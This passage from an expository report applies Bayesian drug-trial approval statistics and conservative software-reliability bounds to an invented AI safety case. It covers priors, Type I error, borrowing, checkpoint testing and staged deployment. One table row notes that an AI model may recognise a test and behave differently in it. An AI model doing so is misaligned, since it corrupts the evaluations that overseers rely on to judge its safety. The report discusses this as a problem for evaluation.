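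The prior was equivalent to fewer than two cases, so it had almost no effect on a result based on 170. The trial shows that regulators accept a Bayesian analysis whose error rate they can check in the usual way. It offers little guidance for a safety case in which the prior affects the result as much as the tests do.

### Direct reading of the posterior

In the second approach, the regulator treats the posterior probability as the probability that the drug works. If it is 0.98, the probability that the drug does not work is 0.02, and the regulator decides whether that risk is small enough in the circumstances. The FDA considers this approach appropriate for trials that borrow outside data, provided that the prior reflects those data accurately and comprehensively.

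For the invented AI model, a pass mark of 0.95 would mean that the regulator accepts up to a 5% chance that an approved model's failure rate is over the limit. That 5% is correct only if the prior is correct. With full borrowing, the prior assumes that the new model has the same failure rate as the old one. If a change in training has raised the new model's failure rate to the limit, the model still has a 93% chance of passing.

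### Weighing benefits against losses

The third approach bases the criterion on the consequences of a wrong decision. In its simplest form, the regulator raises the threshold *a* until the benefit would outweigh the drug's known risks. The regulator can also consider how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. A more formal version assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and chooses the criterion with the smallest expected loss.

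With only two possible decisions, the calculation is short. Let q be the posterior probability that a system is safe, L₁ the loss from approving an unsafe system, and L₂ the loss from rejecting a safe one. Approval has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L₁ and rejection has an expected loss of q × L₂. Approval is the better choice when

q > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂).

The pass mark should be 0.95 if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and 0.999 if it is 999 times as bad. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole trial, including which dose to give, which patients to enrol and when to stop.

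This method makes the regulator's values explicit, but someone has to estimate the losses L₁ and L₂. An AI developer's estimates would be a poor basis for c, because the developer bears the losses from delays while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. The method also depends on q, and therefore on the prior, as much as direct reading does.

### Checking a design before the tests begin

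A regulator that does not calibrate still wants to know how often the planned rule would be right. The FDA recommends simulations that use two priors:

- The analysis prior is the one that statisticians will combine with the real data. The company has to fix it in advance.
- The design prior describes which true values are plausible. The simulation draws from it to create artificial trials, and it plays no part in the final analysis.

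Each simulated trial begins with a true value drawn from the design prior. The computer generates data for that value, analyses them with the analysis prior and records whether the trial passes. After many repetitions, the share of trials that pass is the Bayesian power. The share of passing trials in which the drug worked is the probability that a pass is correct.

The smoke alarm example from the first section shows how much the design prior matters. Suppose the inspector installs a batch only if the posterior probability that it is faulty is below 10%. The inspector's analysis prior, based on the supplier's records, is that 20% of batches are faulty, so a batch passes when both sampled alarms work. The table shows how this rule performs if the true share of faulty batches differs from 20%.

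| Share of faulty batches in the design prior | Bayesian power (batches that pass) | Probability that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 53% | 76% |
| 80% | 36% | 45% |

A supplier could make the rule look reliable by reporting only the first row, so the FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. The Type I error rate is 25% in every row, and many regulators prefer it partly because of this stability.

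### Why borrowing cannot raise power under strict error control

Companies usually borrow old data to gain power without recruiting more patients. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that in most common trial designs this is impossible if the regulator also insists on the usual Type I error rate. Their argument has four steps:

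- The old data are already known when the new trial starts, so they are fixed numbers.
- Any rule that uses them, however complicated, therefore comes down to a list of new results that count as a pass.
- For many kinds of trial there is a uniformly most powerful test. Among all rules with the same Type I error rate, it has the highest chance of detecting an effect, whatever the size of the effect.
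- A rule that borrows is one of those rules, so it cannot have more power than the best one, which uses no old data.

A planned trial of 40 children illustrates this. A response rate of 20% would be too low to be of interest, and the regulator allows a 5% chance of a false positive. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same treatment. Without the adult data, at least 13 children must respond for the trial to succeed. The next table shows the results of borrowing the adult data with a pass mark of 0.95, and the results after raising the mark to restore the false-positive rate.

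| Method | Responses needed at 0.95 | Type I error rate at 0.95 | Pass mark that restores the error rate | Responses then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 0.95 | 13 |
| Power prior, discount factor 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 0.97 | 13 |
| Power prior with a discount estimated from the data | 11 | 16% | 0.99 | 13 |
| Mixture prior, equal weights | 12 | 8.8% | 0.98 | 13 |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 0.97 | 13 |

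All the methods make it easier to pass, and all return to the original rule once the analyst corrects the error rate. Dynamic methods do no better than fixed ones, though many statisticians had hoped they would, by borrowing only when the drug works. The analyst has only the new results to judge by, and a trial of a useless drug will sometimes produce results that agree with a favourable prior.

The proof has two conditions. First, there must be a uniformly most powerful test, or at least a most powerful test among unbiased tests, which reject a false hypothesis at least as often as a true one. This condition holds for one-sided tests of a single proportion and for many comparisons of two groups. Second, the old data must be fixed. If they were also random and came from the same distribution as the new data, a gain would be possible, but that would amount to treating both studies as one trial.

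*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) describes an exception to the first condition. A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases at once, and no single statistical test is best for every combination of diseases in which the drug might work. Borrowing between the diseases can increase power for the combinations that researchers consider most likely. The paper cautions that most borrowing methods do not control the Type I error rate, and that a standard correction for multiple tests may be better if a regulator requires strict control.

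At the EMA workshop, Simon Wandel and Anastasia Lesogor described a design that borrows treatment effects from trials in neighbouring populations. They expected it to raise the power to detect a reduction in cardiovascular deaths from about 50% to about 79% without increasing the Type I error rate. Such a design probably relaxes one of the two conditions, for example by also treating the other trials' results as random. A regulator would need to know which condition it relaxes before accepting the claim.

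The conditions hold for the invented AI example, where the regulator compares a count of failures in independent tests with a single limit. Full borrowing with a pass mark of 0.95 amounts to the rule "pass with up to 3 failures in 300 tests". A regulator could adopt that rule without any prior, and it would let through the same 93% of models at the limit. The old tests can justify a more lenient rule if they are relevant, but they do not make the new tests better at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

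Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, propose calculating the Type I error rate of a test that borrows, then giving a test that does not borrow the same rate, so that the two can be compared more fairly. A developer might present a good model's higher pass rate as a benefit of borrowing, but only a difference in power that remains after this adjustment would count in the method's favour.

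### The case for accepting more errors

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think regulators should give up strict control of the Type I error rate when the old data are relevant, rather than have companies stop borrowing from them. A trial takes place in one real situation, and if the prior describes that situation well, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely. Regulators therefore mainly need to judge whether the prior deserves trust.

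*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) explains that an optimistic prior raises both power and the Type I error rate, while a pessimistic one lowers both. It argues that a regulator may reasonably relax the limit on the Type I error rate when a company uses historical data. Regulators have sometimes relaxed it considerably. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues point to epilepsy trials in which the FDA accepted historical patients as the comparison group, although the Type I error rate of such a design can rise to 100%.

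The planners of TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, acknowledge in *Bayesian methods* that their prior increases the risk of a false positive. It draws on an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, and favours the treatment, so a treatment with no effect would have more than a 5% chance of passing a 95% threshold. They considered raising the threshold to 99% but decided against it because that would cancel the gain in power that was the reason for using the prior.

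If the conventional error rate no longer applies, regulators need another measure of the risk. Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the classical type I error*, discuss several, of which the average Type I error rate has received the most attention. It is easiest to understand for a trial that borrows old placebo results. If patients on placebo did worse in the old trial than they do now, borrowing makes a useless drug look effective, and the Type I error rate rises with the gap between the trials. The highest rate may occur at a gap that doctors consider very unlikely. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) describes the alternative, which is to average over the design prior:

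average Type I error rate = ∫ α(h) × π(h) dh.

Here α(h) is the Type I error rate when the true placebo result is h, and π(h) is the design prior's probability density at h, so values of h that the prior makes unlikely contribute little.

This measure can be misleading when a company chooses both priors. In *Historical Data*, a poster for a group of more than 30 industry statisticians, Sailer and Jelizarow note that the average stays under control if the design prior is the same as the analysis prior. A company that used its own prior for both would therefore get a reassuring average whether or not the prior was right. The regulator has to choose the design prior itself, or at least require several.

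An AI developer who borrows an old failure rate is borrowing the quantity under test, as a drug company does when it borrows the treatment effect. The average chance of wrongly approving a model would then be taken over failure rates at or above the limit. A design prior that puts much of its probability on very dangerous models would make this average low, because such models fail often and are easy to catch. Reporting the chance of wrongful approval exactly at the limit alongside the average would reveal this effect.

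### The FDA's objection to error inflation as a measure of borrowing

Some statisticians have proposed using the increase in the Type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier data. The FDA recommends against this for two reasons. A company that borrows assumes that the earlier data are relevant and that the drug has some effect, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what happens if there is no effect. Dynamic methods also borrow less when the observed effect is close to zero, which makes the increase smaller, so the error rate gives an incomplete picture of the prior's influence.

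The first reason is weaker in a safety assessment, because the regulator presumes that the system is unsafe and the dispute is over whether the old evidence is good enough to overturn that presumption. The second reason depends on the details of the method. For example, the mixture prior in the previous section put more weight on the old tests after three failures in 300.

The FDA objects to how borrowing is measured, and it still wants companies to simulate what happens when the drug has no effect in the new population. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*. They tie the extra type I error a trial may incur to the conflict between the old and new data, and adjust the pass mark to match. A regulator could then state in advance how much extra error it will accept at each level of conflict.

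### Differences between the FDA and the EMA

The FDA's draft allows companies not to use the Type I error rate when they and the agency agree that a trial does not need it. The European Medicines Agency has not yet taken a position. In its 2026 concept paper, it asks what should define "technical success" in a Bayesian trial, how to assess error control without frequentist inference, which other error measures might be acceptable, and what a company would have to show to use one of them. It also raises the repeated use of the same prior information, which would matter for an AI developer that wanted to cite the same 2,000 old tests to support several new models.

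Participants in the EMA's 2025 workshop discussed a case in which the FDA accepted a Bayesian result and the EMA did not. They suggested that the agencies differed in how much they trusted the prior information and how they interpreted it. The published summary names neither the product nor the prior, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies disagreed mainly about the statistics or about the relevance of the old data. The EMA also notes that the summary does not represent its official position.

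The workshop report gives more detail about a second case, in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A company was running two trial programmes in parallel with some of the same control treatments, and wanted to borrow survival data between them. Regulators rejected this as the main analysis because they were concerned about differences between the patients, the treatments patients received after their disease progressed, and the higher risk of a false positive. Later treatments can change survival whatever the trial drug does, so two control groups with the same initial treatment may not be comparable.

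Industry statisticians have tried to get a general answer from the EMA. According to Sailer and Jelizarow, their group approached the agency in 2021 and in 2024 formally asked it to approve a borrowing method and a framework for evaluating designs that use it. The request was still under review in 2025. Until the EMA decides, companies have to discuss each design with it individually.

### Comments on the FDA's draft

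In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek called the change on Type I error a major break from the past. They agree with its logic, because substantial prior information may already contradict the assumption that the drug has no effect. They worry most that companies will bring in optimistic assumptions through a favourable prior. They recommend that companies state the prior clearly and let reviewers assess its influence, and they consider it crucial to agree on the success criterion beforehand. They find the FDA's advice on success criteria less concrete than its advice on priors, although this leaves room for case-by-case decisions.

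*Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), a talk by the statistician Frank Harrell, welcomes the draft guidance as the FDA's first to propose purely Bayesian operating characteristics, such as the probability that a pass is correct.

Companies asked mainly for clearer rules. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, wants the FDA to specify when calibration is expected, when it is optional and when other methods are suitable. The drug company EMD Serono asked what the agency expects of interim decisions in trials without calibration, and suggested that companies state in advance how often they will look at the data. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, warned that the documentation requirements could discourage some Bayesian methods, including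 those with noninformative priors.

The request for clearer boundaries would also apply to AI. If a regulator decides case by case whether to calibrate, developers will argue for reading the posterior directly when their prior is favourable and for calibration when it is unfavourable.

### Which standard suits which AI tests

Calibration works well for failures that developers can test for cheaply and in large numbers. In the invented example, the developer needs 597 clean tests instead of 300, which may add little cost if the tests are automated. The developer could also plan a longer series that allows for a few failures. The regulator would then have an error rate of about 5% at the limit without deciding how closely the new model resembles the old one. The developer could still use the earlier results to judge in advance whether its model is likely to pass.

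Calibrating an approval rule to a low Type I error rate does not work for rare catastrophic outcomes. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per test, and the developer can run 10,000 realistic tests. A model exactly at the limit would complete all of them without a catastrophe about 99.9% of the time. Any rule that approves models with no catastrophes in testing therefore has a Type I error rate of about 99.9%, and a regulator that required a rate of 5% could not approve any model.

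In that situation the regulator can read the posterior directly or weigh the losses. Either way, nearly all the support comes from the prior, since 10,000 clean tests barely distinguish a model at the limit from one that is a hundred times safer. A posterior probability of 0.95 would mostly reflect what the developer believed before testing, so the regulator would have to examine the evidence for that belief as the main part of the safety case.

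Some borrowing may be reasonable for tests that fall between these extremes, which are expensive but possible, such as attacks by specialists on a system's safeguards. Before testing, the regulator could give the developer an upper bound on the Type I error rate at the limit, set higher than 5%, and allow borrowing as long as the design stays below it. The regulator would then know how often a model at the limit could pass.

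### Repeated testing of checkpoints

A Type I error rate of 5% applies to one attempt. AI developers save many checkpoints during training and can test each of them, then release one that passes. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly at the limit, and the developer tests each one independently with a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

The calculation assumes that each checkpoint gets new tests and that the results are independent. If the developer reuses the same tests on similar checkpoints, the checkpoints will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance of a false pass will be between 5% and 40%.

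Clinical trials have a related problem when they repeatedly analyse accumulating data on one drug. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) reports that extra analyses raise the Type I error rate much faster than they raise power. With one analysis and a weak prior, an effective drug was 16 times as likely to pass as an ineffective one. With 500 analyses and no correction, it was only twice as likely. With a strong prior centred on no effect, the ratio fell proportionally less, from 44 to 20.

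Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian analysis needs a correction for repeated looks at the data. Many Bayesians argue that a posterior probability depends only on the prior and the data, so the number of looks is irrelevant. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that repeated looks still produce a high error probability, even though it does not appear in the posterior. The Bayesian argument is sound if the prior is right, so a regulator that doubts the developer's prior cannot rely on that argument and has good reason to count the looks.

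The Pfizer-BioNTech trial allowed for repeated analyses of its data by setting higher pass marks from the start. An AI regulator could similarly ask how many checkpoints the developer will submit and set the pass mark accordingly. For ten independent checkpoints, a chance of about 0.5% of wrongly passing each one keeps the overall chance of a wrong pass near 5%. Alternatively, the developer could use internal tests to choose one checkpoint and submit only that one for a single approval test on new material. Either method requires a record of every attempt, including failed checkpoints that the developer then trained further.

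## Conservative Bayesian inference when only part of a prior can be defended

The priors used so far have been complete distributions. Beta(1.2, 200.8), for example, assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, including ranges about which nobody has evidence. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, can rarely defend a complete distribution. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, because similar systems with similar development records did that well. But the assessor may have no reason to prefer one way of spreading the 90% below that figure, or the other 10% above it.

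In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the defensible parts of the prior, considers every complete prior that agrees with them, and reports the least favourable conclusion that any of these priors would give. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for conventional software. Kizito Salako, of City St George's, University of London, co-wrote most of the later papers discussed here, so these papers are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

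### What testing alone can show

Without a favourable prior, a developer needs about 3/p failure-free tests to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below a limit p. That is about 600 tests for the limit of 0.005 but 3 billion for a limit of 1 in a billion, and any failure increases the number needed. The usual references for this problem in software are two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite both and accept that a conservative Bayesian analysis can help only if the assessor's stated beliefs strongly influence the result.

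Analysts often choose a prior from a standard family because it makes the calculation easy, but this can hide the dependence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that the practice suits problems with plenty of failure data. For catastrophic failures, engineers effectively have only failure-free data. Even if a catastrophe occurs, they normally redesign the robot, which makes the failure data obsolete. An AI developer that retrains a model after a bad result ends up with the same kind of record.

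### The simplest bound

Let X be the system's unknown failure probability. The assessor states only one belief, that X is at most ε with confidence θ. Usually ε is the developers' target, and it is stricter than the regulator's limit p. The system then completes n independent tests without a failure.

If the true failure probability is x, the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. The posterior confidence that X is at most p equals S / (S + U). Here S is the chance of a clean record from values of X up to p, weighted by their prior probability, and U is the same quantity for values above p. A sceptic looks for the prior that makes S as small and U as large as the stated belief allows:

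- The share θ has to lie between 0 and ε. A clean record is least likely at the top of this range, so the sceptic puts the whole share at ε, where it adds θ(1 − ε)^n to S.
- The share 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Between ε and p it would add to S and help the developer. Far above p it would add almost nothing to U, because a very unsafe system would probably have failed a test. The sceptic therefore puts it immediately above p, where it adds (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n to U.

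The least confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In the worst case, the system either just reaches its target or just misses the limit. If the regulator's limit were stricter than ε, the lowest possible confidence would be zero however many tests the system passed, because the sceptic could put all the probability above the limit.

In the invented example, p is 0.005 and the new model passed 300 tests. Suppose that ε is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Then (1 − ε)^300 is 0.861 and (1 − p)^300 is 0.222. With θ = 0.9 the least confidence is

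0.9 × 0.861 / (0.9 × 0.861 + 0.1 × 0.222) ≈ 0.97.

| Prior | Confidence after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 0.95 | Chance that a model exactly at the limit passes that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 0.97 | 166 | 44% |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.79 | 653 | 4% |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 0.78 | 597 | 5% |

Every 154 clean tests double the odds that the model meets the limit. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so a short series is enough. The 300 tests are enough to reach a probability of 0.95 for any θ above about 0.83.

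A conservative analysis can thus require fewer tests than one with a uniform prior. The method is cautious about the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, but it takes θ as given. With θ = 0.9, a model exactly at the limit would pass all 166 required tests 44% of the time, far above the 5% that a regulator concerned with Type I error might allow.

### Autonomous vehicles

The best-known application to machine learning concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety using conventional statistics. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used the same figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The first of their five questions was how many miles without a fatality would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver.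 American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The company in the example aims for a rate, ε, that is 100 times lower.

| Analysis | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| RAND method, no prior | 275 million |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

At the time, Waymo, a leading company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even the shortest distance in the table was more than three times that, and it required 90% confidence that the cars were already 100 times safer than people.

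The second and third questions deal with fatalities. After a failure, the assessor also needs a lower limit on X. Without one, a sceptic could argue that a vehicle that met its target would be practically perfect, so the failure proves that this vehicle did not meet it. Zhao and colleagues set the lower limit at 1 in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. With one fatality and a stricter claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the conservative analysis with θ = 0.9 needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. With 43 fatalities and a claim that the vehicle is 20% better than human drivers, it needs 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion.

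These distances depend heavily on the lower limit. If the limit were 1 in 10^12 instead, the formula would give about 2.2 billion miles for the case with one fatality. An assessor who has seen a failure must therefore also defend the lower limit, for which there is even less direct evidence than for ε.

A company may want to treat a fatality as bad luck and continue testing. If the fatality occurred just after the vehicle had reached the human-driver claim with 69 million clean miles, the vehicle would need about 1.5 billion more to recover the claim, according to the same formula. The company may instead want to fix the fault and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

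The last two questions concern a move to another city and an update to the software. They have the same mathematics, and the second is close to the problem of an AI developer with a new model. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that version B is no worse than version A. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and θ is 0.9, the answers for version B are as follows:

- With φ = 1, version B needs no road tests of its own, and the miles of both versions count equally.
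- With φ = 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles.
- With φ = 0.8, it needs around 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that version A needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong direct grounds for believing that A met its target, while the case for B rests on the weaker belief that it is no worse than A. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the minimum confidence in B is zero.

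With φ below 1, a long enough failure-free record for A makes the claim about B harder to support. This is because the sceptic still suspects that A is excellent and B is not, and each further failure-free mile by A makes it more plausible that A is excellent. The theorem covers only versions without failures, so a developer could not apply it directly to the previous model in the invented example, which failed 2 of 2,000 tests.

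Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a trend. Companies report disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, and the rate has fallen as the technology has matured. However, the rate also depends on drivers' alertness and trust in the car, and drivers may become less watchful as the car improves. Even a perfectly measured trend would not show that the newest update continued it. One update can raise the failure rate sharply, and a forecast based on earlier versions would not reflect this until the next failure. The same problem arises when an AI developer extrapolates falling failure rates from several earlier models to the one it wants to release.

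### A worst case for one claim can be optimistic for another

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor cannot use the same one for every question. Their example compares confidence in a limit with the expected failure probability, which is the average of X over the posterior.

In the invented example, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0005 and 300 clean tests, the prior that maximizes the expected failure probability puts the doubtful 10% at about 0.004. At higher values the clean tests would remove too much of its weight, and at lower values it would add too little to the average. Because 0.004 is below the regulator's limit of 0.005, an assessor who reused this prior to check the limit would calculate 100% confidence that the model meets it, when the correct worst case is 97%.

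For this reason, Salako and Muhammad describe conservatism as "relative, not absolute". They work out the worst case for a third kind of claim, the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. A safety case that makes several numerical claims from the same tests needs a separate worst-case calculation for each claim.

### Doubts about independent tests

The bound also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, while a higher λ means that successes and failures come in runs. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the system always repeats its first result, so its chance of a clean record is 1 − x however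 many tests it faces. The assessor states how probable such clustering is. Salako and Zhao conclude that ignoring this possibility can produce extremely optimistic results.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a companion paper, combines this model with partial priors. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence in the claim that the partial prior allows rises at first and then falls. It falls because even a system with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would be expected to fail at some point over millions of tests, while a system just above 1 in 10,000 that always repeats its first result would still have a 99.99% chance of a clean record. In practice, a long clean run could occur because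 the test cases were easier than real use or the checking procedure missed failures.

The fall does not occur if the system might be entirely free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be. In that case the least confidence levels off at

θ / [θ + (1 − p)φ₂],

where θ is the prior confidence that there are no faults and φ₂ is the prior probability of clustering. The reactor example has θ = 0.7 and the same limit of 1 in 10,000. If φ₂ were 5%, the least confidence could never exceed about 93%, and no number of clean tests would reach 95%. The assessor would need evidence about the tests themselves, for example that they resemble real demands and that the checks detect failures. AI assessors have particular reason to ask for it, since many items in a language-model test set are variations on one another.

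A few failures can improve the chance of reaching high confidence, because they rule out a system that only ever succeeds. A long run without failures afterwards can then bring confidence close to certainty, although it takes many more tests. If the failures are isolated and the prior probability of clustering is at least θ, the lower bound on confidence stays at zero whatever the later results. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to check the strength of their prior evidence before they pay for a test campaign.

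### Failure counts that mix different errors

A record can also contain too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which error it made, and an assessor may think it cautious to count all failures together.

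Accounting for the type of error makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make a large difference after a single failure. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. An assessor who accounts for the type of error then needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. This calculation assumes a lower limit on the rate of each type of error. If the assessor can defend only a lower limit on the two rates combined, no number of further correct classifications restores any confidence.

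The difference arises because the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would make almost only one kind of error. A single error of the other kind is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. When the log omits the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the bound for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model also makes two kinds of error, so its developer should record the type of each failure when it happens, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

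### Confidence from staged deployment

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2022 to also use evidence from operation after release. As Salako and Muhammad describe the proposal, the operator releases a system in stages, and before each stage calculates a lower bound on the probability that the system will not fail over a limited future period. The early stages expose few people, and safe operation raises the bound for later stages.

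A separate invented calculation illustrates the idea. It uses a special case that Strigini and Povyakalo studied in 2013. The assessor has confidence θ that a system has no dangerous faults, and no opinion about its failure probability otherwise. After k uses without a failure, the least probability that the next m uses are also free of failure is the smallest value, over all x, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k].

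With θ = 0.9 and no record of use, this guarantee is 90% for any future period. After 10,000 uses without a failure it depends on how far ahead the operator looks:

| Next stage | Least probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 99.6% |
| 10,000 uses | 97.4% |
| 100,000 uses | 92.7% |

The guarantee depends on the size of the next stage relative to the experience so far. An operator who wants to keep it above 99.5% can increase the accumulated use by only about a tenth at each stage. If the system has a fault that causes frequent failures, one will probably occur while it still has few users.

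As with any borrowed deployment record, the next stage has to resemble the earlier ones and the operator has to notice failures. In this special case, a single failure also reduces the guarantee to zero, because it proves that the system has faults. Staged deployment suits harms that are limited each time they occur, but it offers little protection against a failure that would be catastrophic the first time, because only the failure itself would show that the release was a mistake.

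### Objections and replies

The most serious weakness is that θ still needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified to the same standard, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor should then allow for doubts about those records. For vehicles, the most promising source of confidence is a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal procedures for questioning experts, and accept that the same evidence may support several values of θ. The assessor should then show how the conclusion changes with each value.

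In the invented example, the previous model failed 2 of 2,000 tests. Combined with a uniform prior, that record gives only an 8% probability that the model's failure probability was below 0.0005, and an upper limit of about 0.0027 at 90% confidence. A developer that claimed 90% confidence in a failure probability below 0.0005 for the new model (θ = 0.9 for ε = 0.0005) would need other evidence that it is much safer, such as a new safeguard with its own test results. The conservative method reduces the dispute to one short statement that a regulator can question, but it does not supply the evidence for that statement.

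Critics also find the worst-case priors unnatural, because nobody believes that a failure probability must be either exactly 0.0005 or just over 0.005. Salako and Muhammad answer in both papers that the assessor does not have to believe this. The stated evidence does not rule out such a prior, so the doubts that follow from it are legitimate until further evidence does. An assessor who can justify an additional belief, for example about the probability of values between ε and p, can add it and obtain a less pessimistic result. The reply is sound as long as assessors state everything they can defend. If they leave out well-supported beliefs for convenience, the bound will be needlessly low.

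The remaining objection is that the conclusions may be too weak to use. Salako and Muhammad calculate that, under a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free demands before there is a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the software needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor who chose that prior for convenience could not have justified.

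The bound can even fall to zero for software that has handled most of its demands correctly. Salako and Muhammad call objections to this "misguided", since a bound of zero means only that the evidence has not yet ruled out a very bad system. Zhao and colleagues concede that some safety targets will remain too strict to verify, but argue that a disappointing bound shows which evidence is missing. The bound can also show how much testing that evidence would save. In the invented example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the number of clean tests needed by 487.

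## Whether AI test results fit the statistical model

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that every test of the new AI model has the same failure probability p, that the tests are independent, and that p stays the same after release. Under these assumptions, the model passes all 300 tests with probability (1 − p)^300. This formula is the likelihood, and if it is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, however well the developer has justified the prior. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the analyst interprets them with the same wrong formula.

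### Assumptions behind a clinical trial

The design of a drug trial gives analysts reasons to trust assumptions of this kind. AI evaluation often has no equivalent.

| Assumption | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Defined population | Entry criteria specify which patients the result applies to | Users can send a general-purpose model almost any request |
| Random sampling | Patients volunteer, but researchers assign treatments at random | Test writers choose the items, and many items resemble one another |
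| Fixed treatment | Patients receive a specified drug and dose | Prompts, tools, safeguards and updates change how the model behaves |
| Agreed endpoint | The protocol defines success before the trial | Evaluators may disagree about what counts as a failure |
| Subjects who do not respond to being tested | Blinding keeps patients from knowing which treatment they receive | A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it |

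Drug trials do not meet all five assumptions either. Volunteers may differ from other patients, but random assignment spreads those differences over both groups, so the comparison between the groups stays fair. Running two AI models on the same tests gives a similarly fair comparison, but a safety case usually needs the failure rate itself, which the comparison does not provide.

Lee and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Evaluators often have no settled correct answer to score against, so they compare the system with an existing one or with expert opinion. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may also not control updates to that model, and an update can make earlier test results obsolete. Systems with a narrow use come closer to the conditions of a trial. Lee and colleagues examine one that helps a government evaluate tenders, and its developer can describe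 the likely inputs much better than a general chatbot's developer can.

An analyst can correct for some of these problems, such as similar test items, by choosing a better statistical model. Other problems cannot be detected from the test results, so the developer needs evidence from outside the tests.

### Test items that resemble one another

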